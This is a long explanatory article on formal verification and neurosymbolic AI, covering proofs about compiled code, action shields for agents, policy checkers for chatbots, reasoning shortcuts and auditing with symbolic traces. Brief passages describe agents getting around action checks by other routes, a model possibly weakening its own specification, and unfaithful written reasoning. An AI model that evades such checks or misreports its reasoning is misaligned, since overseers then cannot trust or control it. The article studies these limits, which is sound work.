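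Missing requirements are harder to detect than wrong ones. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, examined a project announced as formal verification of "all of the core RV-64 chips" in a virtual processor called SP1 Hypercube. The proofs established strong security properties for some parts of the processor, but people later found gaps that the project team had not known about. Keles wants engineers to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified." This would make such gaps easier to see.

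### The program that runs

A proof about a program's source code does not automatically apply to what the computer executes. A compiler translates the source into machine code, and compilers have bugs. The program also relies on other software, which may be unverified.

Lean itself provides an example of this. Somebody wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing it, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow, a security hole in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. A second bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no specification covered that behaviour.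 The part that the proofs covered held up well. According to the test results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the C code that Lean generated from the verified program never read outside an array.

If a proof is about the machine code itself, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The Signal project did this for one family of processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most PCs and servers. The method works for any programming language, because all of them end up as machine code. But the proof depends on descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and Keles points out that both need to be checked too.

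### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far to make such proofs routine. In October 2026 the company and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks. Verification on this scale was previously infeasible. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code, and Tolmach and Klaus note that verifying it took years of expert work.

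The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means trying millions of inputs. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and reports a crash. The researchers reused these tests as specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

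Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts their length at 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. The difference matters little for reliability, since nobody has to read the proofs.

Reusing the fuzz tests largely avoids the danger that Claude would weaken the requirement to make its own job easier, because the expected outcomes came from tests that already existed. It also limits what the proofs establish:

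- A library that never crashes can still give wrong results. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the property, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture.
- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. They do not cover functions that no chosen test reaches.
- The model assumes a single-threaded program. It therefore excludes errors that arise when several parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other.
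- The researchers compiled the programs for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A user with an ordinary PC runs different machine code, which another part of the compiler produced.
- The model includes a fixed amount of memory and a description of how Linux behaves, and either could differ from a real machine.

Claude also found and patched bugs in some libraries, and for those the proof applies only to the patched version. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these as well. The project establishes a narrow property with great certainty. The property is worth having because crashes and memory errors are a major source of security holes, but a user could easily expect much more from the word "verified".

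### Shields for agents

A shield is a checker for actions. It receives each action that an agent proposes and blocks the ones that could lead to a violation. Take a warehouse robot that must never run out of charge away from its charger. Every step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves a metre or waits. An engineer could build a shield for it as follows:

1. Describe each situation by two numbers, the distance *d* to the charger in metres and the remaining charge *b*.
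2. Mark every situation with no charge left and some distance still to go as forbidden.
3. Work backwards. With one unit of charge at two metres, every possible action leads to a forbidden situation, so mark that situation too. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark. The situations that remain are those in which *b* is at least *d*.
4. During operation, work out where each proposed action would lead, and block it if the result is a marked situation.

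At three metres with four units, the shield lets the robot wait or turn back but not go further out, because it would then be four metres away with three units. A simpler rule that blocked only the step that empties the battery would take effect too late, since the robot would by then have no safe action left.

Marra and colleagues add that a shield can also operate during training, when an agent learning by trial and error would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them. But they stress that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. Suppose the robot's gauge reads one unit too high. With three metres to go and three units left, the gauge shows four, so the shield lets the robot wait. Waiting uses one unit, and the robot is stranded with two units and three metres to go. The engineer can require a spare unit of charge, which covers a gauge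 error of that size but shortens every trip. A pallet blocking the aisle would strand the robot even with a perfect gauge.

A shield can also fail if it gets its inputs from a neural network whose symbols don't mean what the engineer thinks they mean. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of quantities the shield tracks, so engineers often have to simplify the model or accept a guarantee that holds with some probability.

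Perception is less of a problem for software agents, because a tool call is already a formal object. Before an airline's agent can issue a refund, the shield can check the booking number and amount against the rules. The difficulty is in writing the rules and blocking every other way to get a forbidden result. A rule that forbids the command for deleting a table doesn't protect the data if the agent can run a script that empties the table. Delay can also break the premise that the system acts on what the checker accepted, for instance if another agent refunds the same booking between the check and the payment.

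Hand-written rules tend to cover only part of a long policy. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one language model to write rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, and a second to criticise those rules. The rules are in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what, which refuses any request that no rule permits. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for medical agents, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. However, a rule can cover a sentence of the policy and still misstate it.

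*interwhen* (2026) has a language model prove in Lean that each rule-checking program agrees with its formal specification. The same model wrote that specification from the policy, so the proof does not show that the program matches the policy as originally written. The model also writes a map of which program to run in which situation, and any program missing from the map never runs.

### Accuracy and yield

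A checker can raise the accuracy of a system's answers by withholding some of them, even though the model has not improved. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the checker withholds only wrong answers, accuracy rises above 80%, but the yield, which is the share of questions the system answers, falls below 100%.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Yield | Accuracy of accepted answers |
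|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones | 80 | 1 | 81% | 98.8% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones | 72 | 1 | 73% | 98.6% |

The checker in the middle row is complete and very useful, though not quite sound. The checker in the last row also rejects a tenth of the right answers. This hardly affects accuracy, but someone has to deal with 27 withheld answers, eight of which were right. Reporting only accuracy would make the two checkers look almost the same.

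The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model got only 20 questions right, the checker in the middle row would accept those 20 answers and four of the 80 wrong ones, so 83.3% of the accepted answers would be correct. With fixed error rates, accepted answers are therefore less accurate when the model is weaker, unless the checker is perfectly sound.

Letting the model try again after every rejection could raise the yield. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being right, the middle checker's yield approaches 100% and accuracy stays at 98.8%. But the model may get some questions wrong every time. If it gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is 64%. With a sound checker that chance is zero, however often the model tries. Kleppmann can therefore be relaxed about nonsense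 in proofs, but that would be a mistake with a checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers.

### Company policy turned into logic

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a tool for checking chatbots that answer questions about written rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates it with the prices of an imaginary park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $3 for every $5 of credit, but the discount is at most 25% if they do. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

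The check works in three steps:

1. Before anyone uses the chatbot, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. One rule, for example, states that in the low season the fee is 0.75 times the base fee. The system merges variables that mean the same thing, and people can inspect and correct the rules.
2. When the chatbot answers, three language models separately translate the question and the answer into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no admission). A logic solver tests whether the translations agree. In the strictest setting, the check withholds approval unless all three do.
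3. The solver then looks for a case in which the policy and the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the answer follows from the policy and the verdict is "valid".

Here the solver finds one. Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right. With $15 of credits, bought for $9, the discount falls to 25% and the price before tax rises to $38.125. But the visitor pays only $9 for the credits and another $23.125 in cash, which comes to just under $35.34 with tax. The check therefore withholds approval and returns both cases. Two Claude models had accepted the answer when the researchers asked them to judge it.

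To test the system, An and colleagues built 563 question-and-answer pairs from questions about 59 policy documents. Of these pairs, 377 were valid. They made most of the invalid pairs by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or negating the claim. Nobody corrected the translated policies beforehand. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

The researchers report a soundness of 99.4%, but they define soundness differently from logicians. Their figure is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, and the system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. It approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100% by this definition, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the measure has to be read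 together with the share of valid answers confirmed.

They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and reasonably want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. A passenger who has just read that a refund claim is valid needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which is one in 18. Both figures would be better in ordinary use if the chatbot made fewer mistakes than in the test set, where a third of the answers were not valid. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and the check's error rates stayed the same, 98.7% of approved answers would be right.

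The errors probably come from translation rather than from the solver, and the three-way vote only partly addresses that. With a single translation, the system approved 317 valid answers and 27 wrong ones. Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the wrong approvals but also 148 of the right ones, and the accuracy of approvals rose only from 92.2% to 94.4%. One reason may be that language models misread the same sentences in the same way. Another is that the vote covers only the chatbot's answer. All three translations are checked against the same formal policy, so their agreement does not protect against errors in that policy.

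Human correction of the policy seems to do more. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of correction raised the share of valid answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The study had only 18 answers that should have failed, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while making their corrections, and only about a third were new to the corrected policy.

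Their corrections show what the translation had missed. The policy began by ruling out refunds for anyone who did not take a flight that operated, and listed exceptions much later, such as for passengers the airline had refused to board. The language model turned both passages into absolute rules that contradicted each other. The policy also offered a possible refund for delays of five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway would qualify. No solver can settle that question, because the airline has not answered it in writing.

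### Withholding and correcting

A low yield would matter less if the system could repair the answers it withholds. An and colleagues tried this by returning the solver's findings to a language model, which revised its answer. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers marked valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. For these, the solver could provide one case in which the answer was true and one in which it was false. On the documents from the main test, the share rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds.

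The same checker that guided the revisions also judged them, so some of the gain could be wrong answers that eventually passed. A small control suggests that this was rare. It used fourteen questions that the documents did not answer, and after all the revisions the system approved an answer to only one of them. When a panel of language models was the checker instead, it approved answers to nine.

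InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) reports a less encouraging result for checks in general. The test added six reliability layers to a system that extracts records from text. The layers that had models vote on an answer or correct their own work did not recover lost accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and give the same result every time, did better than paying for more models.

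The two results can both be right. A vote shows that something may be wrong with a record, but not what. The solver's counterexample gives the model a fact it had overlooked, such as the visitor's option of buying credits. When a check has no such information to return, the extraction step limits the final result. If extraction gets 80% of the records right, a perfect checker that cannot repair the rest will deliver at most that 80%. InfoQ therefore advises developers to improve the extraction before adding more checks, and to replace generated answers with direct lookups wherever a database already holds the answer.

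## What a symbolic trace lets an auditor see

A symbolic component can block bad outputs, and it can also leave a record of how the system reached a decision. Neurosymbolic AI is claimed to be auditable because this record, or trace, lists the symbols the network derived from the input and the rules the program applied to them. An auditor can then follow the decision and correct it where it went wrong. An auditor of an ordinary network has only its input, its output and the many numbers computed in between.

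Marra and colleagues accept the claim only if the chain of rules is short enough for a person to follow and each symbol means the same thing in the network as in the rules. The system must also use its rules when it answers. A network trained with semantic loss leaves no symbolic trace, because it uses its rule only during training.

### From picture to decision

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. One decision could run as follows:

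1. A picture from the dashboard camera goes into the network.
2. The network outputs a probability for each concept: 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light.
3. The program applies the rule "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian".
4. If the concepts are independent, the probability that there is neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92, and the car stops.

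The trace also shows how much each symbol mattered. Of the 0.92 probability of "stop", a red light alone accounts for 0.72, a pedestrian alone for 0.02 and both together for 0.18. Suppose the auditor sees in the picture that the "red light" was a shop sign. Setting the red light's probability to 0 reduces the probability of "stop" to 0.2, so the car would have driven on. The fault was in perception, and the rule can stay as it is. If the car had instead hit a cyclist and the network had no symbol for cyclists, the auditor would know to add one and include it in the rule.

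### Concept bottlenecks and correction by hand

A concept bottleneck model is a network built for this kind of correction. Its first part predicts concepts chosen by people from the picture, and its second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. The second part can be a logic program or something as simple as a weighted sum. Developers train the first part on examples in which people have labelled every concept. When a user corrects a concept, the model recomputes the answer, and developers can also train the model on the corrections so that it does not repeat the mistake.

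People have to choose the concepts and label them, which takes a lot of work. Some newer versions take the labels from pretrained language and image models instead, but Marra and colleagues warn that this can carry over those models' errors. Labelling the concepts also gives up one of the attractions of neurosymbolic learning, since a system like DeepProbLog can learn to read digits when people supply only the sums.

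A person can correct a concept by hand only if they can see that it is wrong. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a red light, but if a bank's system lists "unstable income" as a reason for refusing a loan, an auditor would first have to find out what counts as unstable.

### What happens before the first symbol

The trace begins with the network's output, such as "red light: 0.9", and doesn't show whether the network responded to the traffic light or to the brake lights of the car in front. Marra and colleagues therefore call such explanations faithful only to the symbolic computation. In the driving example, the trace fully explains steps 3 and 4, but not how the network carried out step 2.

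How useful a symbolic trace is to an auditor depends on where the difficult part of the decision is. When an airline's agent refuses a refund, the fare and the booking date come from a database, so the trace covers nearly everything that could be in dispute. If a language model had to read the customer's email and decide whether the airline had refused to let the passenger board, the trace would leave out the most disputable step. Driving is an extreme case because the rules fit on one line and nearly all the difficulty is in perception.

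It seems the auditor needs to know only whether there was a red light, not why the network reported one, provided that the operator has kept the picture and the symbol "red light" stands for red lights. Nothing in the usual training guarantees that the symbol has that meaning.

### One rule and 27 mappings

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network satisfies the rules and gets the labels right, but its symbols mean something unintended. This can happen because developers usually label only the final answer, here "stop" or "go". The word "pedestrian" in the rule is just a name a programmer gave to one of the network's outputs.

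With two concepts there are four possible situations. For each one, the network can report any combination that leads to the right action:

| What is on the road | Right action | Reports that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

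That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from the true situation to the reported one. All 27 fit every label, but only one is intended. Under one of the other 26, the network reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. More pictures of the same four situations would not correct this, because the car already does the right thing in all four.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a general formula for this count. It counts the mappings that give the right label for every situation in the training data. If the data cover all situations and *M* of them share a label, that label contributes a factor of *M*ᴹ, which is 3³ for "stop" and 1¹ for "go" in the table. The count grows very quickly. If the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, seven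 of the eight situations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give the right labels.

Gaps in the training data allow more mappings. If no training picture shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can output anything in that situation, and the number of mappings rises from 27 to 36. Nine of the 36 would make the car drive on when both are present.

The count does not give the probability that a network will learn a shortcut, since some mappings may be much easier to learn than others. It also rests on the assumption that the network could learn any mapping and starts with no information about what the symbols mean. A pretrained language model already associates the word "pedestrian" with people on foot, which should make serious confusions less likely, although Marconato and colleagues note that such models still get some basic concepts wrong.

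The number falls from 27 to one if each concept has its own network and its own input. Suppose one network sees only the part of the picture with the traffic light and the other sees only the road:

1. With neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the car must go, so both networks must report "no".
2. With a red light only, the road looks the same as before, so the pedestrian network still reports "no". The car must stop, so the other network must report "yes".
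3. With a pedestrian only, the same argument forces the pedestrian network to report "yes".

If both networks receive the whole image, the "red light" network could also respond to pedestrians, so separating the networks is not enough. The argument also requires training images of pedestrians without a red light. Without them, the pedestrian network could output "no" every time and the car would still stop whenever it should.

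A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never asserting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes. A car could comply with "if there is a pedestrian, brake" by never reporting a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues give a similar example with three pictures of digits, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can meet this requirement by reading every picture as 0.

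### The ambulance

As long as the rule and the conditions stay the same, a shortcut does no damage unless somebody relies on the symbols themselves. The car stops when it should, and the program still guarantees that the car's action follows from the reported symbols.

Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps onto the road, and the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", as it always has in this situation. The old rule would have stopped the vehicle because of the red light, but from the new rule and this output, the program correctly derives that the ambulance may go.

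A trace can mislead an auditor even when the rule is unchanged. When the original car stops for a pedestrian, its trace records a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, because it would apply to the symbol "pedestrian" rather than to people. Adding new concepts can spread the confusion. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that has confused pedestrians with red lights and, when it must then learn stop signs, may confuse those with red lights too.

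But an auditor who compares the trace with the picture would see at once that there was no red light. An ordinary network that output only "stop" would have given no such clue. The trace is dangerous mainly to people who read it without the input or cannot judge the input themselves.

### How often networks take shortcuts

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. One task was to add two handwritten digits, and another was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of ones. The training data covered every combination. For each method, they collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the bit task, all the models had learned a shortcut. On the digit task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those trained with semantic loss and all the logic tensor networks had learned one. When the researchers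 made the models process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

This works for addition because a network that reads the two pictures separately must read two typical 3s the same way, and 3 is the only digit that gives 6 when added to itself. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a 2023 proof that, for rules of this kind, training on enough labelled sums also teaches the network to read the digits correctly, with high probability. The proof does not cover a rule that depends only on whether two bits differ. Two equal bits give the same answer whether they are 0s or 1s, so a network could swap 0 and 1 throughout and still get every answer right.

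Separate processing was no longer enough when the data had gaps. In a second test, the researchers gave the models only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each either all even or all odd. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model reports things that are absent or misses things that are present. Logic tensor networks, which compute the sum from the digits they report, scored 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. An auditor checking only the sums would have found few errors, although almost every digit in the trace was wrong.

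The most realistic test used pictures from real drives, with 21 concepts and four possible actions:

| Method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, also trained on concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| A concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The concept score is low partly because recognising 21 concepts in street scenes is hard. Even training on concept labels raised it only to 60.5. But the network trained on actions alone also produced the same combination of concepts for many different scenes, as one would expect from a shortcut. Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The concept bottleneck model, which had no logical rules, did slightly better on both scores, so in this test the better trace came from the labels rather than the logic. However, that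 model also used some unnamed concepts, which an auditor could not have read.

Ordinary neural networks can confuse concepts in the same way. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a single filter in an image network could respond to both red lights and pedestrians. A neurosymbolic system also labels the confused concept, and people tend to trust that the label is accurate.

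### Why the probabilities give no warning

The probabilities in the trace would show an auditor the problem if they reflected the network's uncertainty. A network that has learned only from the labels "stop" and "go" has no basis for deciding whether a picture of a pedestrian should map to the symbol "red light" or "pedestrian". A sensible output would be a 50% chance of "red light only" and a 50% chance of "pedestrian only".

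Many neurosymbolic systems cannot assign probability 1 to "stop" while remaining unsure whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. They output a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent. If a red light and a pedestrian each have probability 0.5, the chance of neither is 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75. "Stop" can reach 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 1. Training rewards a high probability for the right action, so it pushes the network to become certain of at least one concept, whether or not it is the right one.

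According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the independence assumption has this effect for most rules. Not every system makes this assumption, but many do because it greatly reduces the computation needed.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) offers a way around this. Developers train several networks to get the labels right while disagreeing about the concepts. One network might report pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, so their average is uncertain about both. They will agree about green lights if the rules and data fix what that symbol means. In tests on four data sets, including the driving pictures, the method made three kinds of neurosymbolic system less overconfident. It shows auditors which symbols to distrust and developers which concepts to pay people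 to label first, though it does not remove any shortcut. Five to ten networks are usually enough. A later method, NeSyDM, gives similar warnings with a single network that fills in the concepts in several steps, so that one concept can depend on another.

### What the remedies cost

Some remedies can be compared by how many of the 27 mappings they would leave in the driving example:

| Remedy | Mappings left | Cost |
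|---|---|---|
| People label the concepts in one, two or all three "stop" situations | 9, 3 or 1 | Labelling, possibly for every combination of concepts |
| Training also on an ambulance's decisions in emergencies | 4 | A second set of labelled decisions |
| Requiring the network to redraw the picture from its concepts | 6 | A second network, and pictures simple enough to redraw |
| A separate network and input for each concept | 1 | A way to isolate each object in the picture |

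In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Using the ambulance's decisions takes less work and removes the dangerous mappings. In an emergency, the ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so all four remaining mappings identify pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they also indicate a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect either vehicle's decision. Marconato and colleagues found that adding a second task helped greatly in a small arithmetic test. DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0 after training on sums alone and 37.6 after training on products alone, but 99.8 after training on both.

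Redrawing works because a network that gives the same description for two different situations cannot determine from it which one to draw. Redrawing does not prevent a network from consistently swapping two concepts. Isolating each object is simple for two digits on a white background, but a street scene requires either hand-drawn boxes or another neural network to find the objects, and that network also makes mistakes.

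Engineers can also add rules. For example, a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once would expose a network that reports a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. But someone has to think of the rule, and a suitable one may not exist. Engineers can't add a rule to arithmetic, for instance, to help a network read digits.

Prototypes, which are a few labelled examples of each concept, reduce the amount of labelling needed. The network assigns a new picture to the concept whose prototypes it most resembles. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proves that this method leaves no more shortcuts than labelling the concept in every example. The proof assumes that the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation, which is doubtful for concepts that look alike or overlap.

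The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten remedies for shortcuts. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving pictures: concept labels, prototypes, using logic to guess the concepts from the label, and rewarding varied reports. None of the four removed all the shortcuts.

Auditors may have an easier job than developers, because they want to find shortcuts and do not have to prevent them. They have several options:

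- They can check the rules before anyone trains a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, present a program that determines whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. They proved that it never gives a wrong answer, and when it finds shortcuts, a companion program adds rules until none are left. The problem is coNP-complete, so for large sets of rules the check could take exponential time.
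- They can estimate the number of shortcuts with a tool called countrss, which turns the question into one of counting the solutions of a logical formula. It shows how ambiguous a task is, but not which shortcut a given network has learned.
- They can compare the reported concepts with the contents of pictures they have labelled themselves. A few dozen pictures of pedestrians would expose a network that calls all of them red lights. Rare confusions would take many more.

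Renaming the symbols afterwards rarely helps. Swapping the names "red light" and "pedestrian" would fix only one of the 26 shortcuts in the driving example. In most of the others, the network assigns the same symbols to different situations, so renaming the symbols can't tell those situations apart.

### Written reasoning and interpretability

A language model's written reasoning is a much easier record to produce. It needs no formal rules or concept labels, and it can cover considerations that nobody listed in advance. But it can be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, and how faithful current models' reasoning is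 remains disputed. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of symbolic explanations by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, lists checking such generated reasons among the field's open problems.

A symbolic trace has an advantage over a model's written reasoning because the program computes the result only from the listed symbols. An auditor can change a symbol, run the rule again and see exactly what difference it makes. An auditor can also edit written reasoning and let the model continue from there, but the model may reach the same answer anyway.

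Interpretability research could cover what the symbolic trace leaves out. Marra and colleagues mention two methods. One searches a network for a circuit, a small group of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. The other trains a replacement model that imitates the network but has parts that people can understand more easily. Either might show whether the traffic light or the brake lights in front caused the network to report a red light. However, a replacement model may imitate the network imperfectly, so an accurate explanation of the replacement can be wrong about the original.

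These methods also have a naming problem. Researchers name a neuron or another part of a network by looking at what activates it. If it responds strongly to red lights, and they have never shown it a pedestrian, they may name it "red light" and repeat the car engineers' mistake. But their name is based on some evidence of what the part responds to, whereas the engineers of a neurosymbolic system trained only on final labels choose the names before training starts. Interpretability could be used to test whether those names match what the system's symbols represent.

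A related approach extracts rules from a trained network, for instance as a decision tree that gives roughly the same answers. About 29% of the 273 studies in the review by Stan and colleagues do this. The tree is easy to read, but like a replacement model it only approximates the network, and it can become outdated when developers retrain the network.

### Whether traces help auditors

The argument for traces depends on people finding more errors with a trace than without one, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Stan and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 and found few experiments with human subjects. Only a minority of the studies connected their explanations to any policy or risk control. They recommend that tests for high-stakes systems be designed around auditors.

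Mättas and colleagues set a sensible standard for accountability in their survey. They count a result only if the system produces an explicit record, such as an audit log or change history, and there is a defined procedure in which somebody uses it. By this standard, even a detailed trace contributes nothing to accountability if nobody reads it. Papers that only argue for better governance do not count either.

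*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis of 370 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely when the task was to make a decision rather than create something, and when the AI alone did better than the person alone. One reason is that people trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

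This evidence is indirect, since the analysis was not about auditors reading symbolic traces. Scaraggi and colleagues expect shared symbols to help, but they describe neurosymbolic collaboration as underexplored. A neat list of symbols and rules might help auditors find mistakes, or it might reassure them so much that they stop looking at the input. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of auditors the same decisions with planted errors, and giving only one group the traces. Some of the errors should be reasoning shortcuts, because then the trace itself is wrong.

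### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, and companies generally have to keep them for at least six months. The article does not require a record of symbols or rules, so a log of inputs, outputs, times and software versions could satisfy it even if the system were a single neural network.

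Stan and colleagues argue that symbolic records fit these duties well. They suggest logging which rules led to each result, any constraint violations, and links to the versions in use. The versions matter because an auditor cannot reconstruct a decision made in March from rules changed in June.

Symbolic records may be more useful where the law requires reasons. American lenders, for example, have to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. A lender could take these straight from a trace, but only if the symbols mean what they appear to mean. If a network had learned to output "unstable income" for applicants from certain districts, the lender would be giving those applicants a false reason that matched its records.

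Article 12 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays this to December 2, 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the latest date is August 2, 2028.

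## Whether neurosymbolic systems make fewer errors than neural ones

Guarantees and traces can be useful even if a system makes as many mistakes as before. But supporters of neurosymbolic AI also expect it to make fewer mistakes, which needs to be tested with experiments. Many researchers have compared neurosymbolic systems with purely neural ones, but the results are hard to interpret because the systems usually differ in more than the symbolic component.

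### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an airline replaces its refund chatbot with a system in which a language model translates each request into logic and a solver applies the refund policy. The share of right answers rises from 70% to 85%, but the solver may not have caused any of the improvement. The new system might use a newer language model, and it has the refund policy, which the old chatbot may not have been given. If the new system also calls its language model five times per request, the old chatbot should get five tries too. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, is right in at least three of five tries 84% of the time, so a majority vote could have produced nearly the whole improvement.

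To isolate the solver's contribution, the airline would have to run one current language model on the same requests with and without the solver. Both versions should have the policy in their instructions, the same search tools and the same amount of computing. The airline should then repeat the test with reworded requests and changed fees, because a system can do well on a familiar set of questions by learning the quirks of that set.

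The software around a model can strongly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on these games without changing the model. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a similar change raised a later model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

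Neither change added any logic or rules. If researchers carefully tune the software around their neurosymbolic system but run the neural baseline on its default settings, the tuning alone could produce a difference of this size.

### What 313 results can show

Mättas and colleagues extracted 313 results, about two per paper on average, from 152 papers mostly published between 2020 and mid-2026. They sorted the results by goal (performance, understandability, reliability and ethics), by how the neural and symbolic parts connect, and by what the connection does in the system.

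Each result is tagged "measured" if it comes from an experiment, "formal" if it is proved within a stated scope, "claimed" if it is only asserted, or "not evaluated" if nobody tested the property. For example, the gain in valid paths from semantic loss would be measured, the guarantee from the warehouse robot's shield would be formal, and the prediction that neurosymbolic AI "will never hallucinate" would be claimed.

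Mättas and colleagues tie each comparison to a particular task, data set and measure. Their evidence can support the claim that a system made fewer errors on certain questions, but not that neurosymbolic systems are more reliable in general.

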